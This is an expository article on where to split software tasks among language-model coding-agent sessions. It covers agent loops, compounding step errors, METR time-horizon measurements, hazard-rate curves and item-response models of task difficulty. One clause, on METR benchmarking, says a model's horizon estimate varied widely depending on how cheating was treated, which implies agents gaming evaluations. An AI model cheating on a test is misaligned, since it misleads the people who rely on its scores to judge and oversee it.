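# Where to split software tasks for language models whose reliability varies

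## Splitting a software task among language-model calls

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Programmers use these models to work on software through coding agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly and use its output to edit files and run commands. A model may almost always complete one part of a programming task but rarely complete another part of the same length, so anyone who gives it a large task has to decide where to split it and what to check at each split.

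### The agent loop

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) separates a coding agent into the model, which only takes in and returns text, and the harness, the ordinary code around it. The harness runs a loop, which Bolin (2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model replies with either a closing message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. The loop needs little code. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a teaching agent named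 Ark whose loop is 18 lines of Python.

The model keeps nothing between calls, so whatever it needs must be in its context, which is all the text that precedes its next output, including its own earlier output. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) for one call, and Bolin notes that an agent could exhaust it by making hundreds of tool calls in one turn. Codex therefore compacts a long conversation, replacing the history with a shorter list of items that represent it. Ark resends a summary of the files and searches already covered, plus the four most recent rounds. With either method, a detail from a file that the model opened early may be missing when the model needs it, and the model works without it unless it opens the file again.

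### Tasks, subtasks and steps

A task is the whole job as the user states it. A step is the smallest unit used to count a model's work, such as one edit or one tool call. A subtask is a part of the task that goes to a separate model session with its own instructions and result. A split point is a place where one subtask ends and passes its result to the next. One session that works through a five-item plan performs many steps but has no split points, while five sessions that take one item each, in order, have four split points.

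Reliability is the probability that a given model and its harness complete a given kind of task correctly under stated conditions. A verifier is whatever accepts or rejects a result, here a test suite, and it can accept a result that is incorrect. Valente gave Ark ten small maintenance tasks on a toy shop application, once each, with the model gpt-5.4-mini, and it solved eight. Both failed patches passed every test the agent could see, and only a hidden set of tests rejected them. One patch raised the wrong kind of error when a customer record lacked an id. The other renamed a function but left a module using the old name. Ten runs are too few to estimate reliability precisely, since eight successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

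For an invented example, take a web service that sells theatre seats and stores each booking as one nested document in a document database. Its owners want to move to a relational database, which has fixed tables and columns. An experienced programmer would need about eight hours. The job has four parts:

- Schema mapping: decide which table and column each field of the old documents goes to, and what to do about fields that some documents lack.
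- Read path: rewrite the functions that fetch bookings, so that they query the new tables and return the same results as before.
- Write path: rewrite the functions that store and change bookings, so that two customers who click on the same seat at the same moment cannot both get it.
- Data backfill: copy the existing records across while the service keeps running, including old ones in odd formats.

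Everything else depends on the schema mapping. A mistake in the read path will probably show up the first time someone compares an old answer with a new one, but a flaw in the write path may go unnoticed until two requests arrive within a few milliseconds of each other.

One session could do all of this in order, or a main session could start subagents, which are further sessions that each receive a part. Today's coding agents start subagents freely, but to very different degrees. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) examined 354 runs of each of three agents and found that the average number of subagents per task rose from about 16 to 68 as tasks got harder. On one set of hard tasks, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, started about 134 per task. Codex had an average peak of three or fewer subagents working at once. Leading products differ so much that there is evidently no settled practice.

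### Where splitting comes from

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) treated a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram" and divided a small indexing program in two ways, by processing stage and by the design decisions each module hides from the others. The two versions could be identical once assembled, but a change in how the program stored its lines, similar to the storage migration, required changes to every module in the first version and only one in the second.

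Dividing work among calls to a language model is a much newer practice. In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) defined chaining as breaking a task into steps, each completed by an independent run of a model, with the output of some steps used as input to the next. They took the idea partly from crowdsourcing, where people had long split jobs to guard against the limits of a typical worker. In their study of 20 users, chains gave the better result about 82% of the time. Some participants also found faults by running one step of a chain by itself, much as a programmer runs a unit test.

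In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had a model list easier subproblems and then solve them in order, each with the earlier answers in its prompt. Compared with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning in one go, this raised accuracy from 31.8% to 74.0% on joining the last letters of twelve words, and from 16.2% to 99.7% on translating commands into longer action sequences than usual. In the remaining mistakes on the letter puzzle, the model seldom picked a wrong last letter, and mostly dropped or doubled one while attaching it to the string so far.

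In *Decomposed Prompting*, Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) went further and gave each subproblem its own prompt and worked examples, so that a planning prompt could call the others like functions in a software library. When a GPT-3 model could not find the letter at a given position in a word, they split that subproblem again, into numbering the letters and finding the letter with the right number. Separate prompts outperformed a single prompt that spelled out the same procedure, which is better evidence for splitting a task than a comparison between two different procedures would be. Another motive was that separate prompts left room for more examples within GPT-3's 2,049-token limit.

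The argument is still used, although context windows are now much larger and database work is very different from letter puzzles. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a workflow in which a main agent gives small, bounded tasks to fresh subagents, and cites decomposed prompting for the claim that a model does better on small, clearly specified problems. It adds a reason more relevant to long sessions, which is that a subagent starting with a clean context cannot inherit an early mistake or an irrelevant detail from previous tasks.

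*Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes divisions of a task that people fix in advance from divisions that the model makes as it works, with mixtures in between. A fixed division is predictable and lets its designers build in checks for known weaknesses, but it cannot adapt to the input. A model can adapt the division to the input, but it may also skip a necessary subtask or add a useless one.

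### How errors compound

In a chain of steps, an early error can spoil everything after it. The usual first estimate assumes that all N steps are necessary and that each is correct with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are correct is then p^N, so ten steps at 95% each succeed together about 60% of the time. With a better model, at 99% per step, the chance of a fully correct run falls below one half at 69 steps (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026).

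| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Results from real runs fall both above and below the figures in this table. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the exact probability that a run succeeds is the product of each step's probability of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. These probabilities differ from the steps' average success rates. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its jobs and gets each step right 90% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate per step is 95%, which would predict that it completes ten steps in 60% of jobs. It actually does so in about 67%, because its errors are concentrated in half of the jobs. The study found this effect in ALFWorld, a simulated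 household where an agent acts through text commands. Multiplying the average rates underestimated the success rate for every run longer than a few steps.

Long tasks can also succeed less often than the product of their parts' success rates predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a test of ten models, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. At that rate, it would be expected to complete 0.758^4, or 33%, of tasks about four times as long, but it completed 22.2%. *Beyond pass@1* attributes the gap to correlated errors, with agents persisting in a wrong turn. Correlation can't be the whole explanation, because at a given average error rate, errors that cluster in the same runs leave more runs without errors. The later parts of long tasks, or long tasks as a whole, must also be harder. If the first quarter of a long task succeeded at the short-task rate, the 22.2% result would mean that each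 of the other three quarters succeeded only about 66% of the time.

Repairing errors can make a long run much more likely to survive. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models a run that, while free of errors, has a 3% chance of picking one up at each step. An unrepaired error then has a 5% chance of ending the run at each step. Without repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of repairing an error, about six in ten do. Those per-step rates are chosen for illustration, but the paper also cites measurements of SWE-agent, an early coding agent, running GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one edit had failed.

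### What a split point can change

Grouping steps into subtasks does not change the chance that all of them succeed. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, all ten succeed 60% of the time. If they are split into two subtasks of five, each subtask succeeds 77% of the time, and 77% of 77% is still 60%. Giving the four parts of the storage migration to four fresh sessions therefore gains nothing by itself. It may slightly lower the chance of success, because each handover can also fail. Three handovers at 98% each would reduce 60% to 56%.

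Splitting a task helps only if something else changes too. The pieces may become more reliable because each session has less text before it and narrower instructions. At 98% per step, the ten steps all succeed 82% of the time. The split may also make it possible to catch and repair an error before other work builds on it. It may also change the information available, which helps if a session gets a document or tool that the previous one lacked, but hurts if the handover leaves something out.

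*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tried to separate such effects in the task of building whole programs. On randomly drawn tasks, subagents gave a small gain at several times the cost, and the gain was larger on hard tasks. The study then gave a single agent some of the suspected advantages of subagents. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, adding one sentence that told the agent to probe the reference program moved its score toward the score with subagents. Once a single agent's progress had slowed, a chain of fresh sessions also made faster initial progress than a resumed session. A good part of the apparent benefit of dividing the work may therefore come from more checking and a cleaner context. Subagents also wrote more modular code on one program where they kept a clear lead, but the study did not test modularity separately in a single agent. As newer models check and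 divide their code more on their own, the gain from parallel subagents shrinks.

Splitting a task is hardest to justify when each step depends on what the previous one found. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) argues that a sequential job gains from several agents only if a handover brings new observations or new capabilities, since passing a result along cannot add information and may lose some. Its example is fixing a bug by interpreting a failing test, finding the cause and writing the patch. A single agent already has the earlier findings in its context, whereas three specialists have to pass them on. However, this argument doesn't address how well a model uses the information it has, and the experiment with fresh sessions suggests that less text can help. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) also bases the decision on how closely the parts of a task depend on one another, and finds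 little advantage in subagents for tightly coupled tasks. In the storage migration, the read path and the backfill can go ahead separately only after the schema mapping is fixed.

If every step were equally reliable, pieces of equal length would do as far as errors go, and the only choice would be how many. An overall reliability of 60% can come from ten steps at 95% each, or from nine steps at 99.5% and one at 63%. In the second case, about nine in ten failures begin at the weak step, so a check directly after it would be far more useful than one at the halfway mark. In the storage migration, the code for concurrent writes seems most likely to be the weak step. Where to split the work depends on whether that guess is right and whether anyone can know before the work starts.

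## How success falls as tasks get longer

The best-known measurements of how reliability changes with task length come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times people on software tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agents' success rate to the time people took. If that curve held for parts of tasks as well as whole ones, a programmer could use it to estimate how reliable a two-hour piece of an eight-hour job would be, and whether four such pieces would do better than one long session. But the curve is most trustworthy where agents succeed about half the time, and a subtask in a long chain has to succeed far more often than that.

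### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a script that converts data between two formats, with only example files to show the rules, takes about an hour. Rewriting parts of a trading simulator to run on a graphics processor takes about eight hours.

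The researchers had skilled professionals do most of the tasks and set each task's length to the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks they relied on their own estimates. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. The current procedure uses six runs per task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of regularly updated results. For each agent, the researchers fitted this formula for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

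p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit gives two numbers, h and β. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon, the task length at which the curve passes through 80%, is h divided by 4^(1/β). When β = 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

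A time horizon measures a task by how long it would take a person, and agents usually finish several times faster. METR timed contractors who were new to the code. When Kwa and colleagues compared them with the maintainers of METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues. The agents' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A repair that takes a maintainer 20 minutes may therefore count as anything from about 100 minutes to six hours on METR's scale.

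### Current values

METR released its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about one human working week (40 hours) and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The 40-hour figure is second-hand and has no error range, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

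Earlier values had very wide ranges. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She explained that the suite had few very long tasks and that many of the human completion times for them were guesses. In May 2026 METR began warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The new suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which should make estimates of long horizons more reliable. Estimates also depend on the task suite and the scoring. GPT-5's rose 55% when METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, and GPT-5.6 Sol's ranged from about 11 hours to over 270, depending on the treatment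 of cheating, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recounts.

A horizon measured on METR's suite may also be a poor guide to other work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks of two to four hours and 35% of those of four to eight hours. A METR-style curve with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.83 would give about 90% on a three-hour task. Part of the gap may come from how task length is measured, if OpenAI's hours are those of people who already know the code, but a team deciding how to split its work can't assume that METR's horizon applies to it.

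### Three curves that agree near 50%

Ten unchecked subtasks must each be about 99% reliable for all ten to succeed 90% of the time, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. METR explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Anyone who wants a 99% horizon therefore has to extrapolate it from a formula.

The competing formulas come from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given no failure so far. For agents, the minutes a human would need to do the work replace elapsed time.

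Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard is constant. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of 40-hour tasks completes a quarter of 80-hour ones. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own formula, although it has one adjustable number and METR's has two. A chain of independent, equally reliable steps produces the same curve.

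Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard to change along the way:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale and k sets the shape. With k = 1 the hazard is constant. It falls as the task goes on when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for the human professionals. Each time the amount of work completed doubles, the hazard drops by about 24% at k = 0.6 and about 35% at k = 0.37. Hamilton suggested that people may be better than models at correcting their errors, so that someone who gets through the first few minutes rarely fails later.

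In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted Hamilton's analysis and withdrew his view that a constant hazard was the most likely explanation. He wrote that the models' values of k clustered around 0.6 and changed little as models improved. Newer models had a lower hazard at every point in a task, but their hazard fell over the course of the task in much the same way as that of older models.

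METR's formula, the log-logistic curve, can also be read as a survival curve. Its hazard falls throughout the task when β is 1 or less. The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The slope of 0.83 makes the log-logistic curve as steep as the Weibull curve at 50% success.

| Curve | Success on a 10-hour task | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
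| Constant hazard | 84% | 12.9 hours | 6.1 hours | 35 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 74% | 6.0 hours | 1.7 hours | 2 minutes |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.83 | 76% | 7.5 hours | 2.8 hours | 9 minutes |

On a ten-hour task, the Weibull and log-logistic curves differ by two percentage points, too small a difference to detect with a few hundred tasks. For a 99% success rate, one curve allows pieces of nine minutes and the other only two. Ord reports a larger gap, with the 99% horizon on the Weibull curve one-twentieth as long. The size of the gap depends on the fitted slopes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, obtained slopes between about 0.6 and 1.1 for leading models from METR's data. A log-logistic curve with a slope of 1.1 would have a 99% horizon about eighteen times as long as the Weibull curve's.

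The data don't clearly favour either the Weibull or the log-logistic formula. When Hamilton compared them on 14 language models, each fitted better on seven, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic. He estimated that telling them apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain. A smooth formula may also be wrong for short pieces, since Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

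### What the shape implies for unchecked splitting

Suppose that a Weibull curve describes a task of length t, and that someone cuts the task into n equal pieces for n fresh sessions. Nobody checks the pieces, and the handovers lose nothing. If each session behaves as it would on a separate task of length t/n, it succeeds with probability exp(−(t/(ns))^k). All n pieces succeed with that probability raised to the power n:

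exp(−n × (t/(ns))^k) = exp(−n^(1−k) × (t/s)^k)

The factor n^(1−k) is the whole effect of splitting. Splitting adds risk when k is below 1, because the factor is then greater than 1, and reduces risk when k is above 1, because the factor is then less than 1. The table applies the factor to a task that one session completes 50% of the time.

| Pieces | k = 0.6 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
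| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 50% | 61% | 71% |
| 4 | 30% | 50% | 71% | 84% |
| 8 | 20% | 50% | 78% | 92% |

If the hazard falls during a session, the start is the riskiest part, and each split adds another start. If the hazard rises, each split replaces a session that has become riskier with a fresh one. The k = 1 column shows the case covered by the earlier rule, where regrouping steps changes nothing.

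The falling hazard is the basis for one argument that splitting a long plan across agents is strictly worse than leaving it with one agent. Suppose a plan takes 160 hours and an agent has a 40-hour horizon and k = 0.7. A single session completes the plan about 16% of the time. If ten agents take 16 hours each, each succeeds about 69% of the time, but all ten succeed only 2.6% of the time. On this view, an agent that has survived the early hours is less likely to fail in each later hour, and a handover loses that advantage. Any work needed to coordinate the ten agents makes splitting the plan even worse.

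The arithmetic is correct. It relies, though, on the hazard falling within each task, and Hamilton's curve compares different tasks with one another.

### How constant hazards can produce a falling curve

In an invented set of 40-hour tasks, half are easy for an agent and half are hard. The hazard is constant within each task, with a half-life of 400 hours on the easy tasks and 10 hours on the hard ones. The agent completes 93% of the easy tasks and 6% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. On 10-hour tasks with the same mix, it completes 98% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, or 74% overall.

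Those averages of 50% and 74% almost exactly match a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. An analyst who fitted one would report a falling hazard and wrongly predict that four ten-hour pieces would all succeed 30% of the time. After splitting, all four pieces would still succeed 93% of the time for an easy task and 6% of the time for a hard one, so the average would stay at 50%. The 30% comes from multiplying average success rates, which is misleading here because the pieces of a hard task are all hard, as in the ALFWorld household.

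The same effect appears in demography, where the death rate of a mixed population can level off with age because the frail die first, even while every individual's risk keeps rising. Ord raised the possibility in a 2025 footnote, noting that a mix of tasks with different constant hazards would look like a declining hazard. He did not return to the point when he later accepted Hamilton's result. Zhao showed that any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less, and any Weibull curve with a shape parameter k of 1 or less, is identical to the average of some mixture of constant-hazard tasks. To illustrate this, Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, fitted a single Weibull curve to the results and obtained a k of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's estimates for leading models.

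Zhao also showed that a horizon curve gives only a lower bound on k, the exponent for a single task. In this model, an agent succeeds with probability exp(−Z × (t/s)^k), where each task has its own multiplier Z, which is high if the task is hard for its length. The spread of Z describes how tasks differ. A Weibull curve with a fitted shape of 0.6 is compatible with every within-task k from 0.6 upwards, and a log-logistic curve with every k from β upwards. More tasks would not narrow the range, because every k in it can produce the same curve.

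The effect of splitting varies just as widely. If all the pieces inherit the original task's multiplier, cutting the task into n pieces gives the same average success as an uncut task n^((1−k)/k) times as long. On the fitted curve with shape 0.6, a task with a 50% average success rate, cut into four, would succeed 30% of the time if the within-task k is 0.6, 50% if it is 1 and 63% if it is 2. All three results are consistent with Hamilton's data, so the falling curve is not evidence that splitting is harmful.

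It is also plausible that the hazard, the chance of failure per unit of task length, differs between tasks. OpenAI reports that its own agents' success rates on different kinds of research task range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models. Success also falls more slowly with length than it would under a constant hazard, where doubling a task's length would reduce a 46% success rate to about 21%. OpenAI reports 35%. Large differences between tasks would produce this pattern, but so would a hazard that falls during each task.

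### Running the same task twice

Running each task several times reveals whether an agent fails occasionally on every task or consistently on some, which the horizon curve does not show. The probability that r independent runs of the same task all succeed is called pass^r. Suppose an agent completes half of all 40-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance of completing each one, pass^2 is 25%. If it always completes half the tasks and never completes the others, pass^2 is 50%. Real agents fall between these extremes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, never on another third and sometimes on the rest.

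Zhao uses pass^2 to estimate the within-task k. One run of a given task succeeds with probability exp(−Z × (t/s)^k). Two independent runs both succeed with the square of that, exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k). This is also the chance that a single run succeeds on an equally hard task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. The equality holds for every value of Z, so it also holds for the average over tasks:

pass^2(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

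With a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. With k = 0.6, it is as hard as succeeding once at a task of nearly 3.2 hours, and with k = 2, at a task of 1.4 hours. If a graph's horizontal axis counts doublings of task length, the pass^2 curve is therefore the single-run curve shifted left by 1/k doublings. A shift of more than one doubling means the hazard is falling, and a shift of less than one means it is rising.

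Zhao proves, for a much wider class of curves than the Weibull formula covers, that the shift is at least one doubling whenever the average hazard from the start of the task to each point never increases. A measured shift clearly below one doubling would therefore rule out both a constant and a steadily falling hazard, as long as the rest of the model holds.

### What METR's repeated runs show

METR has published two sets of results from individual runs. The earlier set has 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs, and the later one has 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. The sets share 155 tasks, so the later one is only partly an independent test. Zhao estimated 1/k for each model with enough repeated runs, which covered 33 models in the earlier set and 20 in the later one.

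No model in either set had a 95% interval for 1/k entirely above one, so the repeated runs give no evidence that the hazard falls within a task. For most leading models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the estimates were below one, suggesting a rising hazard. GPT-5's estimate was about 0.30 in the earlier set, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. This table counts the leading models whose whole interval was below one.

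| Data used | Earlier set | Later set |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The middle row shows Zhao's analysis repeated with only pairs of runs from different batches. Runs launched together may share a fault in the testing equipment and fail together for reasons unrelated to the task, which would raise pass^2 and make the hazard appear to rise. The result held for all five leading models in the earlier set. In the later set, only five of the ten models had enough suitable runs, and the intervals for two of those five included 1.

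The bottom row is more damaging because, in the later set, no leading model's interval stayed below one once Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed on people. Across all eligible models, the median 1/k was 0.78 on those tasks, 0.98 on tasks with estimated times, and 0.66 on both kinds together. The effect is stronger in the combined data than in either part, which may be due to how the two kinds of task are mixed. Zhao names this and errors in the human times as possible causes, but establishes neither.

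The analysis also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, that METR's decisions to rerun a task did not depend on how earlier runs went, that the single-run curve is log-logistic, and that faults do not persist from one batch to the next. The first assumption would fail if METR's longest tasks were unusually hard for their length. Zhao's test for correlation within batches was also weak, detecting a true excess correlation of 0.1 in only 5% to 13% of simulations. However, the correlation between runs would have to be at least 0.57 for any leading model in the earlier set to reach a constant hazard, which is a high correlation for shared faults to produce.

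Another analysis of METR's data gives a similar average. Merlet Echavarría found that requiring four runs to all succeed shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 in the earlier set and 2.4 in the later one. With a constant hazard, the factor would be four. Zhao converts those factors into values of 1/k of about 0.61 and 0.63, but the estimates use the same runs, so they share most of the same weaknesses.

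On balance, the evidence no longer supports the argument that splitting is strictly worse. Results from models up to early 2026 give some support to the claim that a fresh session beats a continuing one, but only under assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

### Observing one task at several lengths

Even a within-task k well above 1 would not prove that agents get worse as they work, because METR observes each task at only one length. To interpret k as showing how the hazard changes during a task, Zhao has to assume that a two-hour task is like the first two hours of an eight-hour task. Without that assumption, a k above 1 means only that the risk of failure grows more than proportionally with human time. An agent's errors might accumulate during a session, or longer tasks might contain harder kinds of problems. Fresh sessions would help with accumulated errors but would not make the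 problems easier.

METR's choice of tasks makes short and long tasks harder to compare. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because separate sessions could each work on one. It wants long tasks to be coherent. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has been tried. A ten-hour piece of such a task may be quite unlike a ten-hour task from the suite.

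Zhao proposes an experiment with nested prefixes, in which agents repeatedly attempt versions of the same task that stop at different points. For the storage migration of the theatre-booking service, the shortest version would stop after the schema mapping, a longer one would include the read path and the longest would be the whole job. Suppose an agent completes the eight-hour migration 50% of the time and the mapping takes two hours. Under a Weibull model, the agent would complete the mapping 74% of the time if k = 0.6, 84% if the hazard is constant (k = 1) and 92% if k = 1.5. Every run uses the same migration, so differences between tasks cannot explain the result. Zhao adds that experimenters could insert a known error into the agent's work to see whether the agent repairs it or goes on to make more.

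Prefixes alone would not show whether a fresh session resets the hazard. The experimenters would also need to have a fresh session do the last two hours of the migration, starting from a correct version of the first six. If k = 0.6 and the hazard depends on how long the session has been running, a session that has completed six hours correctly should finish the last two about 90% of the time, against 74% for the fresh one. With k = 1.5, the continuing session should finish about 78% of the time and the fresh one about 92%. If the two sessions did equally well at every point tested, the hazard would depend on the part of the migration being done, and replacing the session would not by itself make any part more reliable.

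## Difficulty and context: why equally long subtasks differ in reliability

Two pieces of the storage migration might each take a programmer two hours, but the model can still be less reliable on one of them. That piece may contain a harder problem, or the model may start it with six hours of its own earlier output in the context. Starting a new session shortens the context but does not necessarily make the problem easier.

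### Repeated runs that agree

In METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, repeated runs of the same task had the same outcome more often than task length alone would predict. Six independent runs would all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time if each had a 50% chance of success, and about 74% of the time if each had a 95% chance. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the fitted curve relating success to task length gave the right success rate for every task, and the runs were independent, every run would have the same outcome in about 60% of the sets of runs. The actual figure was 83%.

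The most likely reason equally long subtasks differ in reliability is that some are harder for a model in ways their length does not show. Faults shared by a batch of runs may also contribute.

Results on individual tasks suggest that at least some of the differences are real. METR (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6, on six public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always complete. Opus 4.6 always completed one task that Opus 4.5 never did, and both models always failed another. Most of the improvement came on tasks that involve optimising something, at which Opus 4.6 seems particularly good. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon drops from about 12 hours to just over 7, so a few tasks of one kind can change the estimate a great deal.

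### Difficulty as a separate quantity

Examiners use item-response theory to place students and exam questions on one scale, so that a student's score does not depend on which questions happened to come up. Nguyen and Fithian applied it to agents and tasks. In their model, an agent with ability α completes a task of difficulty θ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(α − βθ)))

where β sets how sharply success falls as difficulty rises. A task's difficulty has three components: an amount predicted from its human time, an amount it shares with similar tasks, and an amount peculiar to itself. Even so, repeated runs of one agent on one task agreed more than this allowed, and the researchers had to add a further correlation between them. Two agents of equal overall ability may therefore find different tasks hard, and a team that changes models may find that the weak step in its job has moved.

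Human time predicts difficulty well across METR's full range of tasks, but difficulty changes little below 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If the pieces of a job behave like METR's separate tasks, cutting a half-hour subtask into ten may produce ten subtasks that are each nearly as hard as the original. *BRIDGE* (2026), which fitted an item-response model to several benchmarks, found instead that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The two findings differ mostly on short tasks, and even if average difficulty follows a straight line, equally long tasks can vary widely in difficulty.

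Differences in difficulty between equally long subtasks matter most when a subtask has to succeed much more than half the time. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length, or odds of 4 to 1. If the odds are 20 times better on an easier task of the same length, its chance rises to 99%. If they are 20 times worse on a harder one, its chance drops to 17%. Given equal numbers of all three, the agent completes only 65% of them, because the harder tasks reduce its chance by 63 percentage points while the easier ones raise it by only 19.

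Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the size of this effect with another item-response model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but under a minute on tasks picked at random. METR's published value was about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because they described average-difficulty tasks. In the comments, people who work with METR objected that its curve is fitted to all the tasks of each length, so it already accounts for the variation in difficulty. Moss conceded that METR's method did not describe average-difficulty tasks, but maintained that the lower estimates hold if the recorded human times are correct.

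That condition is doubtful. METR estimates that 80% of single timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks use a length supplied by an expert. One of the statisticians who replied to Moss had built a similar model that treated those tasks separately, and its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. Some of what looks like hidden difficulty is therefore probably mismeasured time. This doesn't much help a team planning a migration, which has only its own guess at how long each part would take.

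Models also occasionally fail very short tasks that should be trivial, and METR's curve is sensitive to those failures. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the fitted 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. In a separate note, METR (2026) estimated that showing an agent is 99% reliable at a given length would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of that length, since a narrower set might miss the kind of task the agent fails.

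### When the hardest part decides

A long task may fail more often because it has more steps, or because it is more likely to contain a very hard one. Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* models the second possibility. The Bradley–Terry model, used for contests such as chess, gives each player a strength, and a player of strength A beats one of strength B with probability A/(A + B).

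In Hilton's version the contest is between an agent and a task. The task draws one random number for each of its n_T subtasks, representing their difficulty, and the agent draws n_M numbers from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if its largest number exceeds the task's largest. Since the overall largest is equally likely to be any of the numbers drawn, the chance of success is

n_M / (n_M + n_T)

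If n_T is proportional to human time, this is METR's formula with a slope of exactly 1. Hilton found that METR's code gave slopes between 0.71 and 1.13 for 14 language models, mostly a little under 1. Errors in the human times would flatten the curve and so lower the slope.

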